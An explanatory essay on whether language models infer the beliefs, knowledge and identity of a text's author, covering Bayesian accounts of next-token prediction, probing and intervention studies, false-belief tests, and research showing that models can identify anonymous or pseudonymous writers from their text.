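# Do language models track what a text's author knows and believes?

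## What it means for a language model to track what a writer knows

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, such as encyclopedias, novels, forum posts and scientific articles. The people who wrote those texts lived at different times and disagreed with one another, and many of them were wrong about something. To predict their words well, a model may need to estimate what each of them believed, even where the rest of the collection contradicts it. Researchers disagree about how far language models do this and what evidence would show it.

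A model tracks a writer's beliefs if its predictions or internal state change as those beliefs change. A thermometer tracks temperature in the same sense, so the word does not imply understanding or awareness.

### How a language model works

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the usual formal definition. A language model is a conditional distribution

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

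that is, the probability of the next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. A token is a chunk of characters, often a whole word but sometimes a fragment. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

Training starts with random values for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the program computes. The program predicts the next token of a real text, and a procedure then adjusts the parameters to bring the prediction closer to the token the writer used. At first the program does no better than chance at continuing "The cat is on the", but after billions of these steps it gives "mat" a high probability. The target is always what somebody wrote, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that nothing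 in this objective favours the truth.

A model with no training beyond this is a *base model*. It continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed voice. *Chat models*, the kind most people use, write as an assistant by default. Developers make them by training a base model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the chat model.

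The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and successive layers revise that vector based on the preceding tokens. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. These intermediate numbers are called the model's *activations*. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every text. If it forms any estimate of what the writer of a new text believes, the activations are the place to look for it.

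Researchers look for such tracking in two ways. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some property, such as a belief, from the model's activations. They can also use an *intervention*, which changes the activations while the model is running, to see whether the output changes too. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component or a direction. A more precise one is activation patching. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains it with capital cities. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" while swapping in one saved piece from the first run. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that piece carries information the model uses.

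### Author, narrator, character and persona

Several people can stand behind one text, and they need not know the same things. Take an invented passage:

> Tom locked his letter in my desk before he caught the ferry. I burned it the same night, unopened, and I have never told anyone why. He still writes to ask whether the damp has got into the letter.

Suppose these lines open a novel whose last chapter reveals that the letter was a will. The *author*, the person who wrote the novel, knows about the will from the start. The *narrator*, the "I" of the passage, knows that the letter is gone and why, but not what it contained. Tom, a *character*, knows what the letter was but wrongly believes it is still in the desk.

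Suppose a user asks a chat model to discuss the passage as a critic who has read only this page. The critic is the model's *persona*, the speaker it is writing as. The critic knows that Tom is mistaken, but not what is in the letter or why it was burned. If the whole novel was in the training data, the model may well have information about the will that its persona lacks. A *speaker* is whoever a stretch of text belongs to, including the user and the assistant in a conversation.

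A model that confuses Tom, the narrator and the author makes recognisable errors. It might give Tom the narrator's knowledge by having him mourn the burnt letter, or give the narrator the author's knowledge by having the narrator mention the will on page two.

### Pat and the vacuum chamber

Andreas gives a small demonstration with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In his prompt, Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf at the same moment in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicts the bowling ball will land first, then added that this was incorrect because a vacuum chamber has no air resistance. Andreas took the most probable token at every step, so the difference does not come from random sampling.

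The added correction is the most informative part because it rules out the simplest explanation for Pat's wrong answer, that the model lacked the relevant physics knowledge. The narrator gives the right answer a sentence later, so the output attributes one view to Pat and another to the narrator.

These are two samples from one model, and OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions, so they are not clean evidence of what text prediction alone produces. Andreas also prints a failure from the same model that no author with coherent beliefs would write. It describes someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them in childhood.

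There is a further difficulty. Pat is a character, and the prompt says outright what Pat's background is. Authors seldom do this for themselves. A reader has to infer what an author knows from the text, and statisticians call such an unobserved quantity, one that helps to explain what they do observe, a *latent variable*. Take an undated letter with the line "My boy came home from the Great War with a cough, and our doctor blames the night air." A model might track three separate things about its author:

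- Who the author is: a parent, probably writing in the 1920s or 1930s, and probably not a physician.
- What the author believes: perhaps that night air can cause a cough, or at least that the doctor's opinion is worth passing on.
- What the author cannot know: that a second world war will begin in 1939, or that doctors will one day prescribe antibiotics.

Either can occur without the other. A model could date the letter correctly and still have its author recommend penicillin. It could also repeat the view about night air without estimating anything about the author, since the letter has just stated that view.

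A speaker's *knowledge boundary* is the line between what the speaker could and could not know. Users sometimes impose one with a *prompted cutoff*, an instruction to answer using only what people knew before a given date. Ignorance is harder to observe than belief because it shows mainly in what a text leaves out. People are also bad at imitating ignorance. Psychologists use the term *curse of knowledge* for the failure to set aside what one knows when speaking for, or reasoning about, someone who knows less.

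### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Someone who says that a model tracks an author's beliefs may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model's output fits the author's beliefs.
2. Researchers can read those beliefs from the model's activations.
3. Those activations cause the output.

A model's behaviour is enough to test whether its output fits what the writer believes. The experimenter needs pairs of texts that differ in what the writer believes and in as little else as possible, with wording that the model is unlikely to have memorised. Some of the writers must also hold false beliefs, because otherwise a model that always produces the truth would score perfectly without tracking what any writer believes.

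To show that a writer's beliefs can be read from a model's activations, a probe must succeed on texts it was not trained on, and the experimenter must rule out shortcuts. If every flat-earther in the data writes about astronomy and nobody else does, a probe for belief in a flat Earth may have learned only to detect astronomy. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that even a sound probe establishes only a correlation. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

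Testing the causal claim requires interventions, because a model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities from the activations: the depth of nesting, a distance, and which open bracket must close next. Removing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's attention to the bracket that must close next destroyed it.

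Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less clear-cut result in a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They studied a *truth probe*, which is meant to separate true from false statements, while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They broke the model's activations down into many candidate features, then ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

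Nearly all the flips that the researchers broke down by direction went from "True" to "False", and the answers did not become more accurate. So an intervention can control a model's output without changing anything we would call a belief. The test for an author's beliefs has to be more specific. After the intervention, the model should write as if the author held the other belief, and the rest of the text should still make sense.

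Information can drive a model's output in a form that a simple classifier misses, so a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in models that count objects in images. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

On the mainstream philosophical theories that Millière and Buckner summarise, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. Satire could test the last condition. If a model misreads a satirist as sincere, its activations should encode the belief it has wrongly assigned to the author, and its continuation of the text should reflect that belief.

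### The moved-object story

Psychologists asked a similar question about children and animals long before language models existed. *Theory of mind*, a term from 1978, is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a person standing by a closed window who hears a friend say that it is a bit hot in here and understands this as a request to open the window.

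The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. Children under four tend to say the box, where they know the marble is.

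Researchers can put the same story to a language model as a sentence to complete. In the version that Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used, one character leaves an object in one place, say a box, and a second character moves it to another, say a basket. The passage ends with words such as "John believes the book is in the". The researchers then computed

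log p(box) − log p(basket),

which is positive when the model favours the original location. Every story also has a twin in which John is present for the move and so holds a true belief. Without the twins, a model that always favoured the first location would appear to pass. The researchers also varied which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last.

Sally and John are more like Pat than like the writer of the letter, because the story describes everything that bears on their beliefs. A model that handles the story well may still be poor at inferring what an unnamed author knows.

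### The rival explanation

A model could produce all of these outputs without keeping a separate record of what anyone believes, if it had learned only associations between words, topics and styles. The word "physicist" often occurs near correct physics. In teaching materials, "has never seen this demonstration" may often come before a wrong guess. Letters from the 1920s do not mention antibiotics, so a model continuing a letter in that style will tend to leave them out too.

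Trott and colleagues found that the models they tested leaned more towards the book's original location, and so towards attributing a false belief to John, after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This effect was separate from that of whether John had seen the book moved. People often write "she thinks that" about things that are doubtful or false, and a model could learn this pattern from word statistics. Human readers showed the same effect, with a size near the middle of the models' range.

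In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model might pass theory-of-mind tests by recognising patterns in its training texts and feedback, which came from people who have a theory of mind. As one check, they propose making the container in the story transparent. The character can then see what is inside, so a model that still assigns the character a false belief is probably following the familiar plot. That failure could have another explanation, though, because Keller and Eisenmann describe work in which many such errors disappeared once the text stated that one can see through a transparent bag.

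Whether next-word prediction involves a record of someone's beliefs depends on how a particular model makes its predictions. Saying that a language model only predicts the next word therefore doesn't support the rival explanation. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy and compare it to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

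The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model keeps a record of what a writer believes, one new fact about what the writer has seen should change everything that depends on it, even in unfamiliar wording, and one change to the activations should shift many different outputs together. If the model has only associations, its output should follow the surface of the text and go wrong when the style suggests beliefs the writer doesn't hold, as in a letter in antique prose that mentions the internet. Experimenters can design their materials around this difference. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories in which a model could not succeed by naming the most recent location, copying a phrase or recognising a stock plot.

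## Why predicting text rewards a guess about its author

During training, a model incurs a penalty, called the *loss*, on every token. This is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. It is small when p is high and grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard result that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the process that produced the text, which for human writing includes the writer.

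### A sum over possible authors

Let x be the text so far and y a possible next token, and let the index a run over possible authors. The rules of probability give

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

The first factor, p(y | x, a), is the probability that author a, having written x, would continue with y. The second, p(a | x), is the probability that a wrote x. The best prediction is therefore an average of what each candidate author would write next, weighted by how likely each is to be the writer. The equation holds however one groups the authors, so a candidate can be an individual or a group with similar habits. Joshi and colleagues, for example, propose that models learn a persona shared by truthful writers.

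Each new token changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(a | x, y) = p(a | x) · p(y | x, a) / p(y | x).

Before the first token, each candidate author's weight is their share of the training text. A candidate then gains weight with each token that they were more likely to write than the candidates were on average.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this lowers the loss. Suppose that one web page in a hundred about the Moon landings is by someone who thinks NASA staged them. A page then refers to "the so-called astronauts". If hoax believers write "so-called" there with probability 0.2 and everyone else with probability 0.001, the weight on a hoax believer rises from 1% to about 67%. A few lines later comes "they did it all in a", which hoax believers continue with "studio" with probability 0.3 and others with probability 0.01. A predictor that has updated its weights gives "studio"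 a probability of about 0.20, while one still using the original 1% gives it 0.013. If the next word is "studio", the losses are 2.3 and 6.3 bits (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). The first predictor's loss is about four bits lower because it took account of the writer's probable false belief.

How quickly the probabilities settle on one candidate depends on how the candidates differ. Riechers and colleagues describe a reader narrowing down the language of a text, then its genre, its author and the author's attitude. Sometimes a single token is enough to tell the candidates apart. In one of their artificial datasets, half the sequences mention Mr. Dursley and half mention Mr. Wonka, and once the name has appeared, a trained model confidently predicts the right one from then on.

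When candidates differ only in how often they do something, the evidence builds up slowly. Riechers and colleagues also trained models on sequences of coin flips, each produced by one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. With many coins in the bag, the average extra loss from not knowing which coin was drawn is about 1/(2n) after n flips, measured with natural logarithms, so doubling the number of flips halves it. On a fair coin the loss rose at first, because the first few flips of any coin make it look biased. The opening words of a text could mislead a model about its author in the same way.

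### What a network has to keep

The formula determines what probabilities a perfect predictor produces, but not how it computes them. A table that listed every possible text with the right probabilities for its next token would satisfy the formula without containing any entry for authors. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar machine, now known as Blockhead, that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It passes for a person by looking up answers that programmers prepared in advance.

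The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a real network can't hold such a table and has to treat many different texts alike. Riechers and colleagues point out that a predictor can merge two texts without losing accuracy if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The network can therefore use the same internal state for two authors who would write the same words from here on, even if their beliefs differ.

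Two texts may call for the same next word but different words a paragraph later. A network that represented both texts the same way would predict those later words less well, so training on one token at a time still rewards a model for retaining facts about the author that matter only later.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such summaries inside small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They generated the training sequences from hidden processes with three to five states, so they could calculate the probability an ideal observer would assign to each state after any sequence. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to those probabilities. The map recovered the pattern the probabilities form, even when it was an intricate fractal.

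In one of their processes, different sets of probabilities about the hidden state often lead to the same next-token prediction. For this process, distances between points in the network's activations closely followed distances between the ideal observer's probabilities (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31). The researchers found the whole pattern only by combining all the layers. They call an ideal observer's set of probabilities a "belief state". The term refers to the observer's uncertainty about the process, so finding a belief state in a network is not the same as finding an author's belief.

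A network can predict perfectly without this linear arrangement, as does a transformer with hand-set weights that Shai and colleagues cite for the same task. Training may still favour the arrangement. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts connect a context to its next word. They proved that the next-token objective and gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting parameters, together push the network towards representing each concept along a single direction. If authors' beliefs behave like these concepts, a simple probe has a fair chance of finding them.

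### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the same sum to *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters. If the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Its developers had not trained it specifically to learn from such lists.

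Xie and colleagues suggest that the ability comes from predicting ordinary documents. A biographical article tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts it better if it has worked out that it is reading a biography. In their theory, every training document starts with the random choice of a latent concept θ, which governs the statistics of the whole document. The prediction is then

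p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ.

This is the sum over authors with concepts in place of authors, written as an integral because the concepts may form a continuous range. As examples accumulate, p(θ | prompt) concentrates on one concept, and the model behaves as if it had selected that concept. The inference is *implicit* because no part of the program has to calculate p(θ | prompt). A model that has matched the probabilities of its training text will behave this way regardless of how it computes them.

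The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the model matches the training distribution exactly and that the prompt is based on a concept also used to generate training documents. The examples must also be informative enough to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between them. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the prompts were built from concepts absent from training. If the same holds for authors, a model will struggle with a writer unlike any in its training data, although Xie and colleagues think models might cope with new combinations of familiar parts.

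Researchers disagree about whether large models perform Bayesian inference in the strict sense. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research that tested them for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if a learner gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads on the next flip, its forecast for the flip after that must also be 70% when averaged over the possible results of the next flip. The researchers found that language models violate this condition and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. A model can depart from the exact rule and still shift its predictions towards the right author, so the finding is stronger evidence against strict Bayesian inference than against the general idea that models make guesses about the author.

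### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas built a small experiment in which he knew exactly what every author believed. Its world consists of propositions such as "cats are mammals", and it has three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, 𝒜, and B-type authors believe a different set, ℬ. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Equal numbers of the three types write an encyclopedia together. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions drawn at random from those the author believes.

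He generated 10,000 articles and trained a language model on them. The model was a 512-dimensional LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called its hidden state. The articles contained no label for the author's type. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each A-type or B-type article is consistent with one set of beliefs.

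Articles sampled from the trained network mostly did the same. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. A perfect copy of the encyclopedia would give almost exactly a third of each. The small excess of O-type articles could be due to chance or to occasional errors by the network, since one proposition from ℬ turns an A-type article into one that only an O-type author could have written.

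A short calculation shows what the network stood to gain by inferring the author. It is not in Andreas's paper, and it assumes that 𝒜 and ℬ are the same size and do not overlap, that each proposition is one token, and that authors may repeat themselves. Suppose the first k propositions all come from 𝒜. A B-type author could not have written them. An O-type author chooses from twice as many propositions as an A-type author, so is half as likely to produce each one, and 2⁻ᵏ times as likely to produce all k. The three types started with equal shares, so the probability of an A-type author is

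1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ).

The probability that the author is A-type is 2/3 after one proposition from 𝒜 and 32/33 after five. An A-type author always chooses the next proposition from 𝒜, and an O-type author does so half the time. A predictor that ignored the author would always give 𝒜 a probability of one half.

| Propositions so far, all from 𝒜 | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next is from 𝒜 | Bits saved by inferring the author, if it is |
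|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 | 0.98 |

Andreas also trained a linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token. On new articles, it recovered the author's type 98% of the time, about as well as any observer could do under the same assumptions. After five propositions, an ideal observer guesses A-type if all five come from 𝒜, B-type if all five come from ℬ, and O-type otherwise. The guess is wrong only when an O-type author's five propositions all come from the same set. For an O-type author, this has probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. A third of the authors are O-type, so the observer is right in 1 − (1/3)(1/16) of cases, or about 98%. The hidden state therefore held almost all the available information about the author's type.

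Finally, Andreas intervened on the network by setting its initial hidden state to the average of its states on A-type articles. The network then generated A-type propositions in 89% of samples and O-type propositions in the rest. It had not been trained to be controlled this way.

Andreas attributes beliefs only to the individual authors a language model is modelling in a particular context, not to the model as a whole, since its samples contradict one another. He argues that when a model is trained on text by authors who disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about a given proposition.

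### How beliefs become text

To extend the argument beyond his encyclopedia, Andreas needed an account of how people's beliefs end up in their writing. He used the belief-desire-intention model, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the current state of the world and desires D, which rank the ways the world might turn out. From these the agent forms an intention I about what to do. In writing, the intention is to convey something that will lead other people to act as the agent wants, and the agent carries it out by producing an utterance U. Andreas writes this as three random draws, where "~" means "is drawn from":

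- (B, D) ~ p_agent
- I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)
- U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The parent who wrote that "our doctor blames the night air" may believe that night air is dangerous and want a sister to keep her own children indoors, and so intend to warn her by writing the sentence. Only the sentence reaches the training data. The parent's belief, desire and intention are latent variables, and Andreas expects models to form internal representations of them for the same reason that they learn grammar without anyone labelling it.

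In this account, beliefs affect the text only through intentions. A parent who thought the doctor was a fool could have written the same sentence to amuse the sister, so a model has to estimate the writer's intentions before it can infer their beliefs.

Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Grammar and general knowledge are of little help in predicting the rest. A model also needs some estimate of what else a person would believe if they thought root vegetables could feel, even though this belief is false and presumably rare in the training data.

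He makes two claims about the language models of 2022:

- **C1.** While predicting words in context, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents it mentions.
- **C2.** These representations then affect the model's predictions causally, in the way that a writer's state of mind affects what the writer writes.

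In the encyclopedia example, Andreas cites the 98% result from the probe as evidence for C1 and the 89% result from the altered initial state as evidence for C2.

A human writer has beliefs before starting to write, but a language model that generates text from an empty prompt does not. Each token it samples narrows down who the author could be. Andreas argues that this difference matters little later in the text, because the earlier text already limits what its hypothetical author could believe.

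### The sentiment neuron

Early evidence from real text comes from product reviews. Like the encyclopedia, a collection of reviews is made up of short documents by people who disagree, and each document tends to be internally consistent. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014. The model learned to predict the text one byte at a time (usually one character in English), without access to the star ratings.

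The researchers then used the network's hidden state to classify reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Andreas's summary gives the impression that the 92% refers to Amazon star ratings. The film reviews are the harder test, because the network had trained only on product reviews.

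Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated reviews. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about wasted money and broken products. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, which the researchers thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

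Radford and colleagues left open why the network had concentrated sentiment in a single unit, but suggested that sentiment may be very useful for predicting the rest of a review. If they are right, the incentive from the formula also applies to real writing, and the network would have learned about the property of reviewers that most affects what they write. Radford and colleagues add that one could not expect a network trained on novels to encode the exact sentiment of a review.

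The unit is weaker evidence about belief. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and they suspect that the network attended mainly to the last few sentences of a long review. A measure of local sentiment will change when a paragraph concedes a fault, even though the author's opinion of the product should stay the same. Radford and colleagues also did not test whether the unit could tell a sarcastic rave from a sincere one. Andreas himself treats sentiment as a fairly low-level communicative intention. For beliefs, he cites his work with Li and Nye (2021), in which they found that a model's activations encode the state of objects in a story.

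### From three author types to real writers

Andreas acknowledges that people do not write random lists of facts and that their beliefs are too complicated to list as propositions. His network trained on thousands of articles from each of only three types of author. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions can divide people into more than a billion types, most of which would never appear in the training data. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, a full set of probabilities over hidden states would need more dimensions than a network's activations have, so any representation of it must be compressed. They leave open what the compression would preserve.

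A model can compress an author's beliefs because beliefs tend to occur together. Someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings probably also distrusts its photographs of the Earth. A model that relies on such regularities will often predict well, but it will assign people the typical beliefs of their group, so it will be wrong about a hoax believer who trusts the photographs.

The encyclopedia also makes it hard to tell whether a network represents an author's beliefs or only the author's type. Each type is defined by the propositions its authors write, and no author lies, stays silent about a belief or draws a conclusion from one. In the worked calculation, perfect prediction requires only the number of propositions so far and whether they came from 𝒜, from ℬ or from both. A network could track that without representing any proposition as something the author believes. The probe and the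 altered initial state would give the same results either way. A better experiment would give A-type authors a belief that they never write down but that follows from propositions they do write, then test whether the network treats it as true only in their articles.

Training may not produce an accurate guess about what an author believes, even where the formula rewards one. The results of Riechers and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues apply to a model that has reached the lowest possible loss on text like its training data. The reward may also be small. Knowing that a writer believes in a hoax reduced the loss on "studio" by four bits, but it would barely reduce the loss on "the" or "of", and most words in most texts are no more revealing than those, so a model can reach a low average loss with a poor estimate of what authors believe.

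Training can also slow down before it gets that far. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that must infer which of several sources produced a sequence. Its main result is that simpler predictors, which use fewer of the preceding tokens, are near-stationary points. Training has almost no slope to follow at such a point, so a network can stay there for a long time even though a better solution exists.

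A low loss does not guarantee good inference on unfamiliar prompts either. In one comparison by Xie and colleagues, an LSTM had a slightly worse loss than their largest transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but was much better at inferring the concept behind a prompt (96% accuracy against 85%).

Andreas answers a common objection, made by Emily Bender and others, that models cannot acquire communicative intent from data written by unreliable authors who share no coherent viewpoint. A third of his encyclopedia's authors believe contradictions, but the network still learned to write like the consistent ones. This result shows only that incoherent training data need not prevent such learning.

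He acknowledges that real models contradict themselves within a single document, and takes this as a sign that they do not infer an author's state as cleanly as his small network did. He notes that programs learning grammar from unlabelled text often settle on the wrong latent variables, and suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. He also doubts that a network with a fixed number of layers can always work out what a person with given beliefs and goals would do, since planning may need an open-ended search. His evidence comes entirely from English, and he describes what it reveals as "narrow slices" of belief, desire and intention that are useful for specific tasks.

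## Inferring a writer's identity, reliability and skill from the text

Andreas knew exactly what each of his artificial authors believed, but nobody has that information about real writers. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether models can infer checkable facts about a writer, such as their name, level of education or chess rating. A model can get these right without working out what the writer knows.

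### Traits and names

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo on essays that people had written for their dating profiles in 2012. The model received about 300 words per person and chose between labels such as "male" and "female". The researchers scored the probabilities it gave to the labels with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Their baseline used only how common each group was.

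| Trait | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: GPT-3.5 | Brier: baseline | Brier: GPT-3.5 | Brier: GPT-3.5, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The model predicted gender, education and ethnicity well. It did worse than the baseline on sexuality, where the baseline was right 93% of the time because one group made up nearly all the profiles. The last column shows the scores after the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often each label was correct. These scores beat the baseline on all five traits, which suggests that the model had picked up some information about age and sexuality but was badly overconfident.

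The researchers also tested whether giveaway words or memorized text could explain the results. When they left out every profile containing a word that revealed the author's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. On student essays too recent to be in the training data, accuracy was 80%. Those students wrote on set topics, so they had less occasion to talk about themselves.

Naming the author is much harder than guessing a trait. A well-known early demonstration comes from janus, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. janus gave GPT-4-base, a model trained only to predict text, a comment from the forum followed by "comment by" and looked at the model's probabilities for the next token. The model gave about 92% to the right author, an essayist who writes as gwern.

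For a comment by another person in the same discussion, the model gave the right name a probability of only about 6%, but this was roughly 1,100 times the probability it gave that name after a comment by somebody else. For gwern, the ratio was about 35. He has posted more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, so his name started with a much higher probability, which could only rise by a smaller factor. In the sum over authors, the 92% for gwern reflects both his large share of the training text and the evidence in the comment.

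### Tests with the models of 2026

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave chat models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Their 18,677 texts were either private or recent. The largest group was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. A co-author who had co-chaired the conference's programme ran that part of the study himself.

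Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments and at least one author for 46% of new papers on language processing, excluding papers that a detector had labelled as AI-written. When it reported at least 25% confidence on the recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time.

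Pseudonyms now offer much less privacy than they did. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using models that could also search the internet.

### What gives a writer away

A model can correctly name a text's author without recognising their way of writing or thinking. *Truesight*, a LessWrong post named after the forum's word for inferring who wrote a text, lists several simpler explanations. The text may state who the author is ("As a German engineer..."), mention a place or company that helps identify them, or have distinctive formatting. The model may also have memorised the text together with its author's name.

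Memorised text can't explain the ICML result, since the reviews were never public. But the models had probably seen other writing by many of the same people, which helped them identify those people much more often. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in a subreddit (a forum within Reddit) over the past year, and 2% of those by users with no recent activity there. Desai and colleagues also asked the model to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0.

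Authors are also easier to identify when they reveal details about themselves. Of 1,559 public peer reviews from journals, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those 106 reviews and in 17% of the rest. It also identified a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* who had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Its explanation cited this phrase, a specialist argument about economic growth and the reviewer's British spelling.

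To measure how much a paper's topic reveals about who wrote it, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each problem. Given only five keywords, it named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. So for more than half the papers, knowing who works on the problem could have been enough to name an author. The higher accuracy with the full text may come from style, but a full paper also contains more citations and technical detail than its abstract.

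To estimate how much wording matters, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise each author's style while keeping the content. On a separate set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, so wording matters a great deal for those reviews. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

Members of a community also tend to write alike. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages of his own, translated from Finnish, about an experiment on whether models could identify him. In 30 attempts, it named him 12 times and another Finnish LessWrong contributor 17 times. The request itself may have narrowed the model's guesses, because when Järviniemi used the same request with one bland sentence about a discussion with his mother, the most common specific guess was Scott Alexander, a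 well-known blogger from the same community.

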